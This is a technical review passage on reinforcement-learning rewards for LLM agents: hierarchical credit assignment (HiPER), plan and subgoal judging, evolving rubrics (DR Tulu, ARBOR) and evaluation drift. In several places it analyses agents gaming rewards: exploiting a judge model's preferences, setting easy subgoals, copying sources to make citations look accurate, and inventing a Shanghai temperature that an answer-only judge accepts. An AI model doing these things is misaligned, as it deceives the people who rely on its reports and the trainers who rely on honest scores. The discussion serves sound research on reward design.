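$$A^{\text{high}}_k = R_k + \gamma^{d_k} V^{\text{high}}(s_{b_{k+1}}) - V^{\text{high}}(s_{b_k}) + \gamma^{d_k}\lambda\, A^{\text{high}}_{k+1}$$

The last term carries credit back from later subgoals. Finally, the choice between KEEP and SWITCH gets

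$$A^{\text{switch}}_t = (q_t - \beta_t)\,\big[V^{\text{high}}(s_t) - V^{\text{low}}(s_t,o_{t-1})\big]$$

where $q_t$ is 1 for SWITCH and 0 for KEEP, $\beta_t$ is the probability the agent gave to switching, and $o_{t-1}$ is the old subgoal. The bracket measures how much better it would be to choose again.

Suppose a household agent has six turns to put a clean cup in the cabinet. Success earns 1 point, so the critic's predictions are estimates of the chance of success. Let $\gamma$ and $\lambda$ both be 1. The critic's prediction is 0.5 at the start and 0.8 when the agent chooses its second subgoal. The numbers here and in the table are invented.

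| Turn | Subgoal | Action | $V^{\text{low}}$ | Executor's advantage | Planner's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (SWITCH) | Wash a cup | Takes a cup | 0.6 | +0.2 | −0.5 |
| 2 (KEEP) | Wash a cup | Walks to the sink | 0.7 | +0.1 | |
| 3 (KEEP) | Wash a cup | Washes the cup | 0.7 | +0.1 | |
| 4 (SWITCH) | Put it in the cabinet | Walks to the cabinet | 0.9 | −0.9 | −0.8 |
| 5 (KEEP) | Put it in the cabinet | Walks away to a drawer | 0.9 | −0.9 | |
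| 6 (KEEP) | Put it in the cabinet | Puts the cup in the drawer | 0 | 0 | |

The attempt fails, so an ordinary outcome reward would discourage every action in it. Here the executor gets credit for washing the cup, because its advantage in the first segment is calculated using the 0.8 chance of success that the critic predicts at turn 4. The decision to switch at turn 4 also gets credit. If continuing to "wash a cup" with a clean cup in hand has a 0.3 chance of success, and the agent gave switching a probability of 0.6, the advantage of switching is (1 − 0.6) × (0.8 − 0.3) = +0.2.

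Both of the planner's subgoals were sensible, but both have negative advantages because the executor went off track at turn 5. With $\lambda$ at 0.95, the value that Peng and colleagues used, the first subgoal's advantage would still be −0.46.

Averaging over many attempts corrects this. If the second subgoal leads to success nine times in ten, as the critic predicts, its advantage is 1 − 0.8 = +0.2 in the nine successes and 0 − 0.8 = −0.8 in the failure. The average is +0.1, so training reinforces the subgoal overall.

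Peng and colleagues prove that if $\lambda$ is 1 and the critic's predictions are exact, the resulting update is unbiased, meaning it points in the right direction on average. Under the same assumptions, they prove that the executor's advantage varies no more than an advantage that ignores subgoals. This is because the segment boundary keeps later luck from affecting the advantages of early actions, and knowing the subgoal makes the critic's prediction more precise. The second proof doesn't cover the planner's advantage, which was the problem in the example. Neither assumption held in the experiments, where the critic was a trained model and $\lambda$ was 0.95.

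### HiPER's results

Peng and colleagues trained two sizes of Qwen2.5 on ALFWorld and WebShop, the household and shopping tasks also used to test TRCA. The table shows success rates averaged over three runs. RLOO, like GRPO, compares attempts at the same task and needs no critic. Some baseline figures come from the earlier GiGPO paper.

| Method | ALFWorld, 1.5B | ALFWorld, 7B | WebShop, 1.5B | WebShop, 7B |
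|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 8.3 | 14.1 | 5.5 | 19.5 |
| PPO | 68.2 | 82.8 | 51.5 | 68.7 |
| RLOO | 69.7 | 75.5 | 52.1 | 65.7 |
| GRPO | 71.1 | 85.4 | 56.8 | 66.1 |
| GiGPO | 86.7 | 90.8 | 67.4 | 75.2 |
| HiPER | 95.3 | 97.4 | 71.4 | 83.3 |

Some of the largest gains were on tasks that require finding and placing two objects, where the 7B model succeeded 95.5% of the time, compared with 79.2% for GiGPO. The smaller model's lead on WebShop is less certain, because its three runs varied by about nine points. With the same 7B model, TRCA, which does use rubric items, scored slightly lower than HiPER on ALFWorld and slightly higher on WebShop. However, the two papers' scores for plain GRPO differ by as much as 14.6 points, so comparing HiPER with TRCA is not very informative.

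Writing subgoals could help even without separate credit. To test this, Peng and colleagues gave the baselines HiPER's prompt and retrained them on ALFWorld with the smaller model. PPO rose from 68.2% to 81.3% and GiGPO from 86.7% to 91.1%, while GRPO fell slightly to 69.8%. HiPER was still 14 points ahead of PPO, the other method with a critic.

Those 14 points may not all come from the three advantages, because HiPER also has a penalty that the baselines lack. The agent loses reward for each KEEP, to stop it from staying on one subgoal too long. Success earns a reward of 10 and the best penalty was 0.3 per KEEP, so an attempt with 16 KEEPs would lose 4.8. Without the penalty, HiPER's success rate falls from 95.3% to 76.6%, which is below PPO with the same prompt. The penalty may fix a problem that only HiPER has, or it may help any agent that writes subgoals. Nobody has trained PPO with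 it, so the experiment doesn't show how much the separate advantages contribute.

The critic's quality also matters. Replacing the smaller agent's critic with one a third as large lowered the agent's success rate to 87.5%.

### Judging the plan

HiPER's critic learns from attempts that the environment marks as successes or failures. No environment can mark an answer to the town council's question this way, so a judge has to supply some of the reward. The judge can grade the plan, the completion of each subgoal, or the plan's result.

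Lu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *PilotRL*, grade the plan. Their agent writes a plan for the whole task and revises the remaining steps after each action. One model both plans and executes, and training has three rounds:

- In the first, a stronger model, DeepSeek-V3, supplies the plans. The agent earns 0 to 2 points for how closely its actions follow them.
- In the second, the agent learns to plan. The judge gives each plan 1 to 5 points for correctness, for how easily the executor can follow it, and for consistent format.
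- In the third, plan scores disappear, and the agent learns from the result of the whole attempt.

All three rounds also reward correct output format and the final result. An efficient success earns 2 points, a success with detours earns 1, and a failure earns 0. The software normalizes the components and adds them.

Across three models and six sets of games and household tasks, the agents averaged 69.6. Using all the rewards at once lowered this to 67.3, and teaching planning before execution lowered it to 68.5. Separate planner and executor models scored 2.7 to 4.9 points lower than one model trained for both. But the separate models skipped the third round, so they were never trained together with a shared reward.

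The bigger concern is that Lu and colleagues used DeepSeek-V3 to write the first-round plans, score the training attempts, simulate the environment and grade the final tests. An agent could score well by learning which features of an attempt lead DeepSeek-V3 to grade it as successful. Plain reinforcement learning averaged about five points less under the same grader, but it also used no plans, so we can't tell how much of the gap comes from grading them.

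### Judging each subgoal

In the second approach, the judge checks whether the agent achieved each subgoal. In *SCRIBE*, Jiang and Ferraro (2026) do this with a library of several hundred rubrics, one for each common skill. They had a language model break past attempts into subgoals, grouped similar ones and wrote a rubric for each group. During training, a small model called the router splits each new attempt into subgoals and finds the matching rubric for each. GPT-5-mini then scores each subgoal from 0 to 3.

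One rubric scores conclusions drawn from numerical limits. It gives three points for a rigorous conclusion, two for one with a minor slip, one for a major gap in the logic, and zero for a wrong or premature conclusion. It also lists common traps. For example, if a whole number *c* has to be less than 44.75, an agent that doesn't go on to state that *c* is at most 44 gets two points. A general instruction to reward "correct reasoning" would leave the judge to decide how serious that slip is.

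The baseline used the same judge to score individual steps, but without the skill rubrics. With Qwen3-4B, this baseline scored 44.6 on a set of tool-use tasks and 51.7 on a mathematics competition, while SCRIBE scored 51.3 and 63.3. The untrained model scored 33.0 and 43.3.

These gains depend heavily on the weight given to the subgoal scores. Jiang and Ferraro used 0.3 for the subgoal scores and 0.7 for the final answer. The table shows the results for other weights.

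| Weight of subgoal scores | Mathematics competition | Tool use |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 51.7 | 33.3 |
| 0.3 | 63.3 | 51.3 |
| 0.5 | 51.7 | 36.1 |
| 0.7 | 33.4 | 29.9 |

With a weight of 0.7, the trained model was worse than the untrained one on both tests. At 0.1 and 0.5, it did much worse on tool use than the baseline without skill rubrics. The comparison of weights used the same tests as the headline results, so anyone training on a new task would have to find a good weight again. The weight also limits the damage when an agent sets itself easy subgoals to collect reward.

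### Training only the planner

In *Encouraging Good Processes Without the Need for Good Answers*, Li, Hu and Wang (2025) train only the planner, and a second model that they don't train writes the answer. The planner chooses and makes the tool calls, so it does much of what an executor does in HiPER. It is meant to stop once it has enough information.

For the calls, the judge checks only whether any necessary one is missing. The reward is the average of several yes-or-no verdicts, minus penalties for repeated and faulty calls. This requires no answer key, which matters because only about 1% of the real questions handled at WeChat have answers that can be checked.

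In one example, a user asks for the temperature difference between Beijing and Shanghai. The agent looks up the weather in Beijing, makes up a figure for Shanghai and subtracts. A judge of the final answer marks it correct, but a judge of the tool calls detects that the agent never searched for Shanghai.

To see how typical this was, Li, Hu and Wang had people label 925 attempts and their answers as correct or incorrect. The judge's verdict on the tool calls matched the human label 74.6% of the time, compared with 65.3% for its verdict on the answer. Judging the calls predicted correctness better because the judge had no reference answer, and a missing search is easier to detect than a plausible invented number.

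They then compared three rewards for an 8B model. With planner-only training, 51.6% of answers to a set of factual questions in Chinese were correct, compared with 45.2% when one model was trained to both search and write, with a judge's verdict on the answer as its reward. Training that same model on an equal mix of the two rewards gave 47.6%. These results used PPO. The planner-only score was 47.4% with GRPO, so much of the gain depends on the training algorithm.

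Other planners are closer to what the word usually means. In *Beyond ReAct*, Wei, Dong and colleagues (2026) train a model to write a graph of tool calls and their dependencies and pass it to an executor. *A Goal Without a Plan Is Just a Wish* (2025) trains a planner first on examples and then on a reward for how much its plan helps the executor. This is the third approach, in which the result of execution determines the plan's reward. Stage-Structured GRPO similarly passes the answer's score back to the plan.

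### Dividing the blame

All these methods have to assign credit when the plan and the execution differ in quality. The bus question has four possible outcomes.

| | Good execution | Bad execution |
|---|---|---|
| **Sound plan**, which includes winter range | The agent finds an independent range figure and writes a good report. | The agent copies the range from a sales brochure and writes a bad report. |
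| **Poor plan**, which covers only prices | The agent notices a warning about winter range in a search result, follows it up and writes a good report. | The agent compares prices, stops and writes a bad report. |

When both are good or both are bad, almost any scheme gives roughly the right lesson. The other two cases are harder.

| Basis of the reward | Sound plan, bad execution | Poor plan, good execution |
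|---|---|---|
| Final result | Discourages the sound plan and the bad execution | Reinforces the poor plan and the rescue |
| Quality of the plan, judged in advance | Reinforces the sound plan but doesn't correct the execution | Discourages the poor plan but gives no credit for the rescue |
| Following the plan | Discourages the bad execution | Discourages the rescue |
| Completing each planned subgoal | Discourages the bad execution but teaches nothing about the plan | Reinforces the work on prices and ignores the rescue |

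No row is right in both columns. The third is the most worrying, because it teaches the executor to ignore evidence that the plan is wrong. PilotRL's first round combines that reward with one for the result, which helps only partly. Suppose each of its three components counts for up to 1 point. An executor that abandons a bad plan and succeeds efficiently gets 1 for format, 0 for following the plan and 1 for the result, a total of 2. One that follows the bad plan and fails gets 1, 1 and 0, also a total of 2. If the first executor succeeds less efficiently, it gets only 1.5 points, fewer than the one that failed. This may do little harm while a strong model supplies the plans, but the agent later has to execute its own.

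Planner-only training avoids penalizing tool calls for a badly written answer. But a single judgment of the planner's whole series of calls still doesn't show whether the agent chose a bad search strategy or abandoned a good one too early.

HiPER handles a rescue better than the first row suggests, because the agent can SWITCH to a new subgoal and get credit for doing so. The poor first subgoal still gets some credit for the success. As with the cup, HiPER relies on averaging over many attempts, and the average measures how well a subgoal works for this particular executor. If the executor usually fails to carry out a sound subgoal, that subgoal will have a low average and training will discourage it. This is reasonable if the executor will never improve, but a mistake if it will soon be able to carry out the subgoal.

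The size of this problem depends on the executor. Let *p* be the chance that it gets a good result from a sound plan, and *q* the chance that it gets one from a poor plan. On average, a sound plan's advantage in the final result is *p* − *q*. This advantage is only 0.2 for a clumsy executor with *p* = 0.3 and *q* = 0.1, but 0.8 for a reliable one with *p* = 0.9 and *q* = 0.1. It falls to 0.15 for an executor that rescues most poor plans, with *p* = 0.95 and *q* = 0.8. The final result is therefore a good training signal for planning only if the executor usually succeeds with sound plans and rarely rescues poor ones.

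Jiang and Ferraro found some evidence for the first half of this. Early in training, their agent executed subgoals erratically, so both good and bad plans often failed for reasons unrelated to the plan. As execution became steadier, the gap between the success rates of good and bad plans widened. The model then got better at preferring plans that work, although it was never rewarded for the quality of its plans. On tool-use tasks, it preferred the workable plan in 68.7% of pairs before training and 75.1% after. The order of events fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, since both abilities could improve with training for other reasons. PilotRL's small advantage from teaching execution first also fits the explanation.

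A record of what the agent did may not be enough to show whether the plan or its execution was at fault. The following example adapts a proof by Zhang. Suppose that every attempt succeeds, and that the executor follows its plan in half of them and departs from it in the other half, for a reason the record doesn't show. The departures may have been necessary, because following the plan would have failed in those attempts. Or they may have been unnecessary, and departing from the plan in the other attempts would have made those fail. Both explanations fit the record exactly, so even a better judge couldn't choose between them from the same text.

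The way out, according to Zhang, is to return to the same situation and try the alternatives. For plans, a trainer could do this without running more attempts. Instead of eight attempts with eight different plans, the agent could write four plans and execute each one twice. Suppose that two of the plans get these scores:

| | First execution | Second execution | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound plan | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
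| Poor plan | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

The planner would learn from each plan's average score, which is higher for the sound plan. The executor would learn from the difference between each execution's score and its plan's average, so the bad execution of the sound plan gets −0.2 and the rescue of the poor plan gets +0.1. With only two executions per plan, one lucky rescue could still put the poor plan ahead. The method also becomes harder to apply once the agent starts revising its plan, because the two executions then no longer share the same plan.

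## Replacing criteria during training

A criterion is useful for training only while its scores differ between attempts at the same question, and they may stop differing as the agent improves. Suppose the agent makes a group of eight attempts at each question. If it meets a criterion half the time, 99% of groups will contain both passes and failures. That share falls to 57% when the agent meets the criterion 90% of the time, and to 8% when it meets it 99% of the time. The agent learns nothing about the criterion from the remaining groups, because every attempt in them gets the same score.

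The arithmetic is the same for a criterion that the agent meets only 1% of the time. But that criterion may become useful once the agent improves, while one that is too easy is usually no longer useful.

A fixed list of criteria can also miss a fault that appears during training. Shao and colleagues showed this in a deliberately small experiment. They trained Qwen3-8B repeatedly on one request, to write a survey of retrieval-augmented generation, a technique in which a language model looks up documents before answering. The only initial criterion was that the survey should mention the first paper on the technique. Some attempts contained Python code, which the criterion did not penalize. In a second run, a language model kept adding criteria, including negative ones about the irrelevant code, and code became less common. A single vague criterion is easy to improve on, and the agent had no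 search tools, but few people writing a rubric for a survey would think to rule out Python code.

### How DR Tulu's rubric evolves

To train DR Tulu, Shao and colleagues gave each question its own list of criteria, which changed as follows:

1. Before training, the software searches the web for the question. GPT-4.1 reads the results and writes initial criteria, which stay on the list throughout training.
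2. Whenever the question comes up, the agent makes several attempts. GPT-4.1 reads them all, including what each one found, and writes up to five new criteria. It writes none if the existing list is good enough.
3. GPT-4.1-mini grades every attempt on the initial and added criteria, and GRPO updates the agent.
4. The software calculates the standard deviation of the grades on each added criterion. It deletes any criterion with a standard deviation of zero and keeps the highest-ranked of the rest, up to a fixed number.

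The new criteria can be positive or negative. A positive one might cover useful information that appears in only some attempts. If one agent discovers that the bus depot can charge only four buses at once, GPT-4.1 can write a criterion about this limit and apply it to every report. A negative one might penalize copying sources word for word, which an agent can do to make its citations look accurate.

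The table shows the fourth step for invented criteria on the bus question, with eight attempts and room for two added criteria.

| Added criterion | Attempts that meet it | Standard deviation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compares lifetime costs | 8 | 0 | deleted |
| Includes replacement batteries in the costs | 4 | 0.50 | kept |
| Specifies how many buses to replace | 6 | 0.43 | kept |
| Copies whole paragraphs from a source (negative) | 1 | 0.33 | deleted |

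The last deletion is questionable because copying is a serious fault. The criterion ranks low because only one report contains copying, and the ranking ignores how much a criterion matters. The ranking also treats a judge's indecision as a useful difference between reports. If the judge is effectively tossing a coin over whether a report is "insightful", the standard deviation will usually be close to 0.5, the maximum, so the criterion will probably stay.

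One group is also a small sample. An agent that meets a criterion 80% of the time will meet it in all eight attempts in 17% of groups, and the software will then delete the criterion even though the agent could still learn from it. The software will also delete an added criterion that all eight attempts fail, such as one about winter range, even if it covers the most important gap in the reports. Neither mistake affects the initial criteria.

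### The gain from evolving criteria

Reinforcement learning raised DR Tulu's average on four benchmarks from 53.9 after supervised training to 65.6. The gains ranged from 6.4 points on general research questions to 16.0 on scientific literature. (The gain of 7.6 points given earlier is an average over a different set of four benchmarks.)

Most of the improvement doesn't depend on changing the criteria. When Shao and colleagues trained with only the initial criteria, the average on three of the benchmarks was at most two points lower, although the gap widened as training went on. Random rewards did worse than either fixed or changing criteria.

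They also compared three kinds of fixed criteria: one general prompt for all questions, criteria a language model wrote for each question without searching, and criteria it wrote after a search. Each run lasted 500 updates and used only questions from a collection about scientific literature. The table's last column averages the three benchmarks on other subjects or on research questions more broadly.

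| Training | All four benchmarks | Scientific literature | Other three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 54.7 | 73.4 | 48.5 |
| General prompt | 54.8 | 80.6 | 46.2 |
| Criteria from memory | 55.6 | 83.2 | 46.3 |
| Criteria after a search | 56.7 | 82.8 | 48.0 |

Criteria written after a search had the best overall average, but criteria written from memory did slightly better on the scientific literature benchmark. The search helped mainly by limiting losses on the other three benchmarks.

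One reason may be that searching makes criteria more specific. For the bus question, "discusses winter range" is a vague criterion that an agent can meet with an invented figure. A specific one would include the range found in a reliable test. Shao and colleagues had a language model with search classify the criteria. It classified 56% of those written after a search as stating a particular fact, compared with 22% of those written from memory and 52% of those added during training.

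The final run took 27,000 GPU-hours, or about 70 days on 16 GPUs, compared with 136 GPU-hours for supervised training. (The thirteenfold ratio in Zhu and colleagues' comparison implies about 10,000 GPU-hours, so it probably refers to an earlier, shorter run.) A strong judge was less important. After 1,000 updates, the average was 59.6 when the GPT models wrote the criteria and graded the attempts, and 58.3 when Qwen3-8B, the model that DR Tulu started from, did both.

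### ARBOR: criteria shared between questions

Each of DR Tulu's criteria belongs to one question, so a criterion about searching for bus prices can't help with a question about trams and goes unused until the bus question comes up again. *ARBOR* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead maintains a small set of criteria that apply to every question.

The agents answer short factual questions by searching the web. The outcome reward is F1, which measures word overlap with the known answer. The added criteria cover only how the agents search and reason.

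A criterion starts as a draft written by a language model. The software selects the attempts with the highest, second-highest and lowest F1 in a group. The model compares the best attempt with each of the other two and describes what the best one did better. The model writes no drafts if the attempts in a group are all right or all wrong.

The draft must then pass two tests on the same group. A judge compares pairs of attempts under the draft criterion, and each attempt's score is its average result, counting a win as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0. The variance of these scores must be at least 0.05, so that the draft separates the attempts. Their correlation with F1 must be at least zero, to rule out a draft that tends to give higher scores to attempts with worse answers.

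DR Tulu has no equivalent of the correlation test, which could reject a criterion that the judge scores at random. But the test's threshold is so low that random scores would pass about half the time. The draft criterion also describes what separated the best and worst attempts in this group, so a positive correlation here is weak evidence that the criterion will help with other questions.

When eight drafts have accumulated, a language model merges them into more general criteria. In one case, three drafts from different questions became "Precise Entity-Attribute Targeting with Canonical Framing". Under this criterion, the agent should establish exactly which person or thing the question is about, using its usual name, before looking up facts about it. The judge later used this criterion for 101 groups.

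The shared set holds at most six criteria, and only two are active at a time. One is the criterion whose scores have correlated best with F1 so far, and the other rotates among the next best. A criterion is retired if its scores barely vary within each of more than five groups in a row, whereas DR Tulu deletes a criterion after one group with uniform scores. A criterion is also retired if its correlation with F1 across all the groups it has scored falls below zero. This correlation test is better than the one for admission because it uses many groups. When the set is full, a new criterion can replace the one whose scores have varied least, if the old one has already been used enough to judge it fairly.

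### Scoring groups with identical answers

For each attempt with a valid format, Liu and colleagues calculate the reward as

$$R_i = \text{F1}_i + 0.1\,\tilde{s}_i$$

where $\tilde{s}_i$ is the attempt's average score on the active criteria minus the group's mean. They multiply negative values of $\tilde{s}_i$ by 0.25 to soften the penalty for an inferior search.

Suppose four agents all correctly answer the question about Sergei Tokarev's university, and their search scores are 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0. Their rewards are then 1.05, 1, 1 and 0.9875. These are almost equal, but if the software divides by the standard deviation, as ordinary GRPO does, the advantages are +1.69, −0.39, −0.39 and −0.91. The weight of 0.1 keeps the criteria from overruling clear differences in F1, but when every attempt has the same F1, the criteria alone determine the advantage.

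This gives ARBOR a training signal from groups that GRPO can't use. With the 8B model, 40.7% of groups had identical outcome rewards, but only 23.4% had identical rewards after the software added the search scores, a reduction of 42%. With the 4B and 14B models, the reduction was about 32%. The effect was largest in groups where every answer was wrong.

Giving each attempt a different reward doesn't necessarily make the rewards useful, since random numbers would also have removed most of the ties. The accuracy of the trained agents is better evidence. The table shows their average accuracy over four sets of questions, with a language model judging whether each answer is correct.

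| Training method | 4B model | 8B model | 14B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, outcome reward only | 55.6 | 56.9 | 60.8 |
| DAPO, which discards uniform groups | 56.1 | 56.7 | 59.1 |
| Fixed criteria for each question | 56.9 | 56.9 | 56.7 |
| Drafts used once, then discarded | 58.6 | 58.5 | 60.1 |
| ARBOR | 59.6 | 61.1 | 62.8 |

ARBOR beat GRPO by 4.0, 4.2 and 2.0 points. The model that judged these answers had also written the criteria and compared the attempts during training, but the gains were nearly the same with another company's model as judge. Exact-match scoring showed smaller gains of 1.5 to 2.0 points.

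Keeping criteria in a memory raised scores by 1.0 to 2.7 points compared with using each draft once. Some of this gain may come from scoring more groups of answers. A group whose answers are all right or all wrong produces no drafts, so the version without a memory has no criteria for scoring it. Liu and colleagues didn't compare ARBOR with a version that keeps its criteria and never retires them, so the gain doesn't show that retiring criteria helps. Their training runs also lasted only 60 updates, which left little time for criteria to become obsolete.

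For the town council, the main obstacle is that ARBOR needs known answers. It uses them to choose which attempts to compare, to admit and retire criteria, and to decide which criteria are active. A trainer could use a judge's overall grade of the report instead, but the correlation test would then favor criteria whose scores agree with that judge's grades. If the judge gives high grades to polished reports with unsupported claims, a new criterion that penalizes such claims would correlate negatively with the grades, and the test would reject it even though it could correct the judge's mistake.

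### Adding criteria without removing any

Motwani and colleagues change the rubric more simply. They start with one criterion and add another every 100 updates, keeping the old ones. The newest criterion has half the weight, and the others share the rest equally. Each older criterion therefore has 12.5% of the weight when there are five criteria, and about 4% when there are 13.

They chose the interval after training models on one criterion at a time, such as plot coherence. The models kept improving on the criterion for all 200 updates, but the overall quality of their stories peaked at around update 100 and then declined. A criterion can therefore become harmful while it still gives different attempts different scores, and a test for zero variance would miss this.

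The judge is a frozen copy of the original model. For each criterion, it compares every pair of stories in a group, and a story's score is the share of comparisons it wins. The table separates the effect of these comparisons from the effect of the growing list of criteria. The fiction column shows how often the trained 4B model's stories beat the untrained model's. The other column shows the improvement on HealthBench over the untrained model, in a separate experiment that added a criterion every 50 updates.

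| Training reward | Fiction, win rate | HealthBench, improvement |
|---|---|---|
| All criteria from the start, direct scores | 57.5% | 8.3% |
| All criteria from the start, pairwise comparisons | 69.6% | – |
| Growing list, direct scores | 55.7% | 13.4% |
| Growing list, pairwise comparisons | 73.9% | 14.6% |

On fiction, pairwise comparisons account for most of the gain. The growing list of criteria added 4.3 points when Motwani and colleagues used comparisons but didn't help when they used direct scores. On HealthBench, the list seems to matter more than the comparisons. Motwani and colleagues suggest that a judge can score medical criteria directly because these are easier to verify, but needs a comparison to decide whether a plot is coherent.

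Three professional annotators also preferred the trained model's stories 70.5% of the time. But the order of the criteria mattered about as much as growing the list did. Win rates ranged from 73.9% to 81.0% across three orderings.

Motwani and colleagues keep the old criteria to prevent the model from getting worse at them. However, they didn't train a model on a list that drops its old criteria, so they can't show that keeping them is necessary. The closest they came was a run that used direct scores and randomly left out criteria. It won 65.7% of its comparisons on fiction, more than either of the other runs with direct scores. Leaving out a criterion temporarily may therefore do little harm, but this run didn't drop any criterion permanently.

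Keeping everything also costs more. Eight attempts make 28 pairs, so with 13 criteria the judge makes 364 comparisons for each question.

For long tasks, Motwani and colleagues propose adding stages along with their criteria. An agent working on the bus question would at first write only plans. Once it had worked through the Plan criteria, it would also do the research, and only near the end of training would it write complete reports. The early attempts would be short and take little compute. But with two Plan criteria and 100 updates for each, the agent would write plans for 200 updates without carrying them out. Motwani and colleagues leave testing the proposal to future work.

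### Skills that are no longer graded

Deleting a criterion that every attempt meets has no immediate effect, because it wasn't affecting the update. It becomes a problem if the agent later starts to neglect the skill. For example, a new criterion might reward reports short enough to read before a council meeting, and the agent might save space by leaving out the comparison of lifetime costs.

If the criterion about costs is still on the list, training strongly corrects the first lapses. When one report in eight omits the comparison, its advantage on that criterion alone is −2.65, while the other seven each get +0.38. If the criterion has been retired, the update doesn't discourage the omission, and the agent's score may rise because its report is shorter.

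Two of the experiments above suggest that training can damage qualities it doesn't reward. The story models got worse overall as they improved on a single criterion, and DR Tulu's short runs on scientific questions lowered its average on the other three benchmarks. Neither experiment measured a skill after retiring its criterion, so the size of the risk is unknown.

DR Tulu never deletes its initial criteria, so the agent risks losing only the skills covered by criteria added later. GPT-4.1 can also restore a deleted criterion about comparing costs if it detects that some reports make the comparison and others don't. But its instructions exclude criteria that apply equally to every response, so it can't restore this one if all the reports omit the comparison. In ARBOR, the reward for a correct answer protects any search skill the agent needs to get the answer right, but the bus question has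 no such reward.

Keeping old criteria in a growing list protects performance on them less than it seems to, because each one's weight falls as the list gets longer. A small improvement on the newest criterion can then outweigh a larger loss on an old one.

As a precaution, the trainer could keep grading retired criteria occasionally, without using the grades as a reward. If a question has as many retired criteria as active ones, grading both in one of every hundred updates would add only about 1% to the number of verdicts. A criterion could return to the active list if fewer than, say, 90% of attempts met it. The trainer would need to choose the questions in advance and return to them regularly, since a criterion about buses can only be checked on reports about buses.

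### A separate list for each stage

Li and colleagues extend DR Tulu's method from the final answer to all four stages. The software keeps a list of criteria for each stage, adds new ones from the judge and removes those that no longer distinguish between attempts. Li and colleagues estimate that their judging costs 60–70% less than DR Tulu's, because DR Tulu's judge grades each criterion in a separate call.

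Keeping a separate list of criteria for each stage makes sense because an agent can master the stages at different speeds. After a few hundred updates, all eight plans might list winter range as something to find out, while only half the reports compare lifetime costs. The Plan list then needs a harder criterion, such as "says what to do if no independent range figure exists", but the Answer list can stay as it is. If all the criteria shared one list with limited places, those for reports could displace those for plans simply because the reports varied more.

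When all of a stage's criteria have become too easy, the later scores in its stage return still provide a training signal. They also give some protection against forgetting. An agent that stops planning for winter range will probably do worse research on it, which lowers the plan's return. But if no later criterion covers winter range, the agent can neglect it in all four stages without losing points.

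The early stages are most vulnerable to this problem because only the Answer stage has permanent criteria. A trainer could give each of the other stages one or two as well, such as "identifies what would change the recommendation" for Plan. These would rarely affect training once the agent had learned to meet them, but they would penalize the agent if it stopped meeting them.

The experiments don't show whether stage criteria need to change, because none of the runs in Li and colleagues' comparison used fixed stage criteria. The closest evidence is from *DRACO*, where writing new criteria for each group made little difference without step credit. Changing the criteria also makes progress harder to follow, since a higher average Plan score may mean only that the criteria have become easier.

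## Detecting evaluation drift

Evaluation drift is a change in what a score measures, so that equal scores at different times no longer indicate equal quality. One cause is easier criteria.

With evaluation drift, the score can change even if the agent's work stays the same. This is different from an agent losing sight of its task. If an agent starts on the council's question and is comparing brands of electric car forty steps later, it should get a lower score, and the evaluation is working if it does.

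Comparisons within a group of attempts remain fair, so drift matters mainly when someone compares scores from different times, for example to decide whether training is still helping or which saved version of the agent to keep.

### A flat score from a better agent

Suppose an agent passes five of ten criteria early in training. Later it would pass those five and three of the others, but the trainer has replaced the five it first passed with new criteria, and the agent passes only two of the new ones. Its score is 5 out of 10 both times.

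| Criteria | Early agent | Later agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5 (retired) | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| 6–10 (kept) | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| 11–15 (new) | 0 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| **Score in the training log** | **5 of 10** | **5 of 10** |
| Score on the old rubric (1–10) | 5 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Score on the new rubric (6–15) | 0 of 10 | 5 of 10 |

The log contains only the row in bold. To find out how the early agent does on criteria 11–15, someone has to grade its old work again. The table is based on the assumption that it fails all five.

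A score can also rise without any improvement in the agent. Suppose the agent passes criteria 1–5 and fails 6–10 throughout training. If the trainer replaces criteria 6–10 with five new ones, three of which the agent could have passed from the start, the score rises from 5 to 8 out of 10. DR Tulu's software could cause a rise like this because it deletes any added criterion that every attempt fails.

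### Four sources of drift

Changing the criteria is the most obvious source of drift, and even rewording one can cause it. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (Mehta, Panavas and colleagues, 2026) describes a criterion that required a poem to avoid alliteration. The judge failed a poem for the words "his heart", so the researchers rewrote the criterion to define poetic alliteration, which could change the verdict on the same poem.

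The judge can also change, sometimes without the trainer's knowledge, when a company updates the model behind a service. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) gave the same research proposals to old and new versions of three open models to test the common assumption that newer judges are stricter. Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5 by about a third of a standard deviation. Gemma 4 was stricter than Gemma 3 on weak proposals and more lenient on strong ones, so adding or subtracting a constant couldn't make their scores comparable.

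Mistral-Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals the same score, but it wrote a specific explanation for each one, and the number of defects it listed still distinguished sound proposals from flawed ones. Someone who read only its explanations might not have noticed that its scores had become useless. The same model's scores did separate good code reviews from bad ones, so a judge needs testing on the kind of work it will grade.

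When the old and new versions each picked the top 30% of proposals, 37% to 59% of the selection changed. The selection also changes when one version scores the same proposals twice, and switching versions added 12 to 35 percentage points to that turnover.

A third source of drift is the material the judge reads. If trajectories get longer during training, the same judge may become less accurate. *Aligning Agents via Planning* (2026) tested how well judges identify the better of two trajectories. Their accuracy was fairly stable below 4,000 tokens but dropped sharply above 32,000, where several judges did worse than chance. Harder tasks may also produce longer trajectories, so length may not explain the whole drop.

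Shortening trajectories to fit the judge's limit can also remove the evidence of a fault. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, planted faults in correct attempts by a simulated customer support agent. One judge read only the customer's request and the agent's final reply. For four types of fault that didn't affect the reply, it flagged between 34% and 76% of the faulty attempts. It flagged the correct versions just as often, because the text it read was identical. When told to check each step, the same model flagged every fault of these types and none of 100 correct attempts.

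Finally, people may revise what they want after seeing what agents produce. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, call this criteria drift. They watched nine practitioners use software that suggests criteria and asks the user to grade a sample of outputs. People needed criteria to grade outputs, but grading also showed them which criteria they needed. Even those who graded some outputs before choosing criteria kept refining their criteria, and some went back and changed earlier grades.

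The council might do the same. After reading three reports that never mention retraining the mechanics, it may realize that it wants every report to cover this. Adding a criterion for this would make the scores more useful, but they would no longer be comparable with the old ones.

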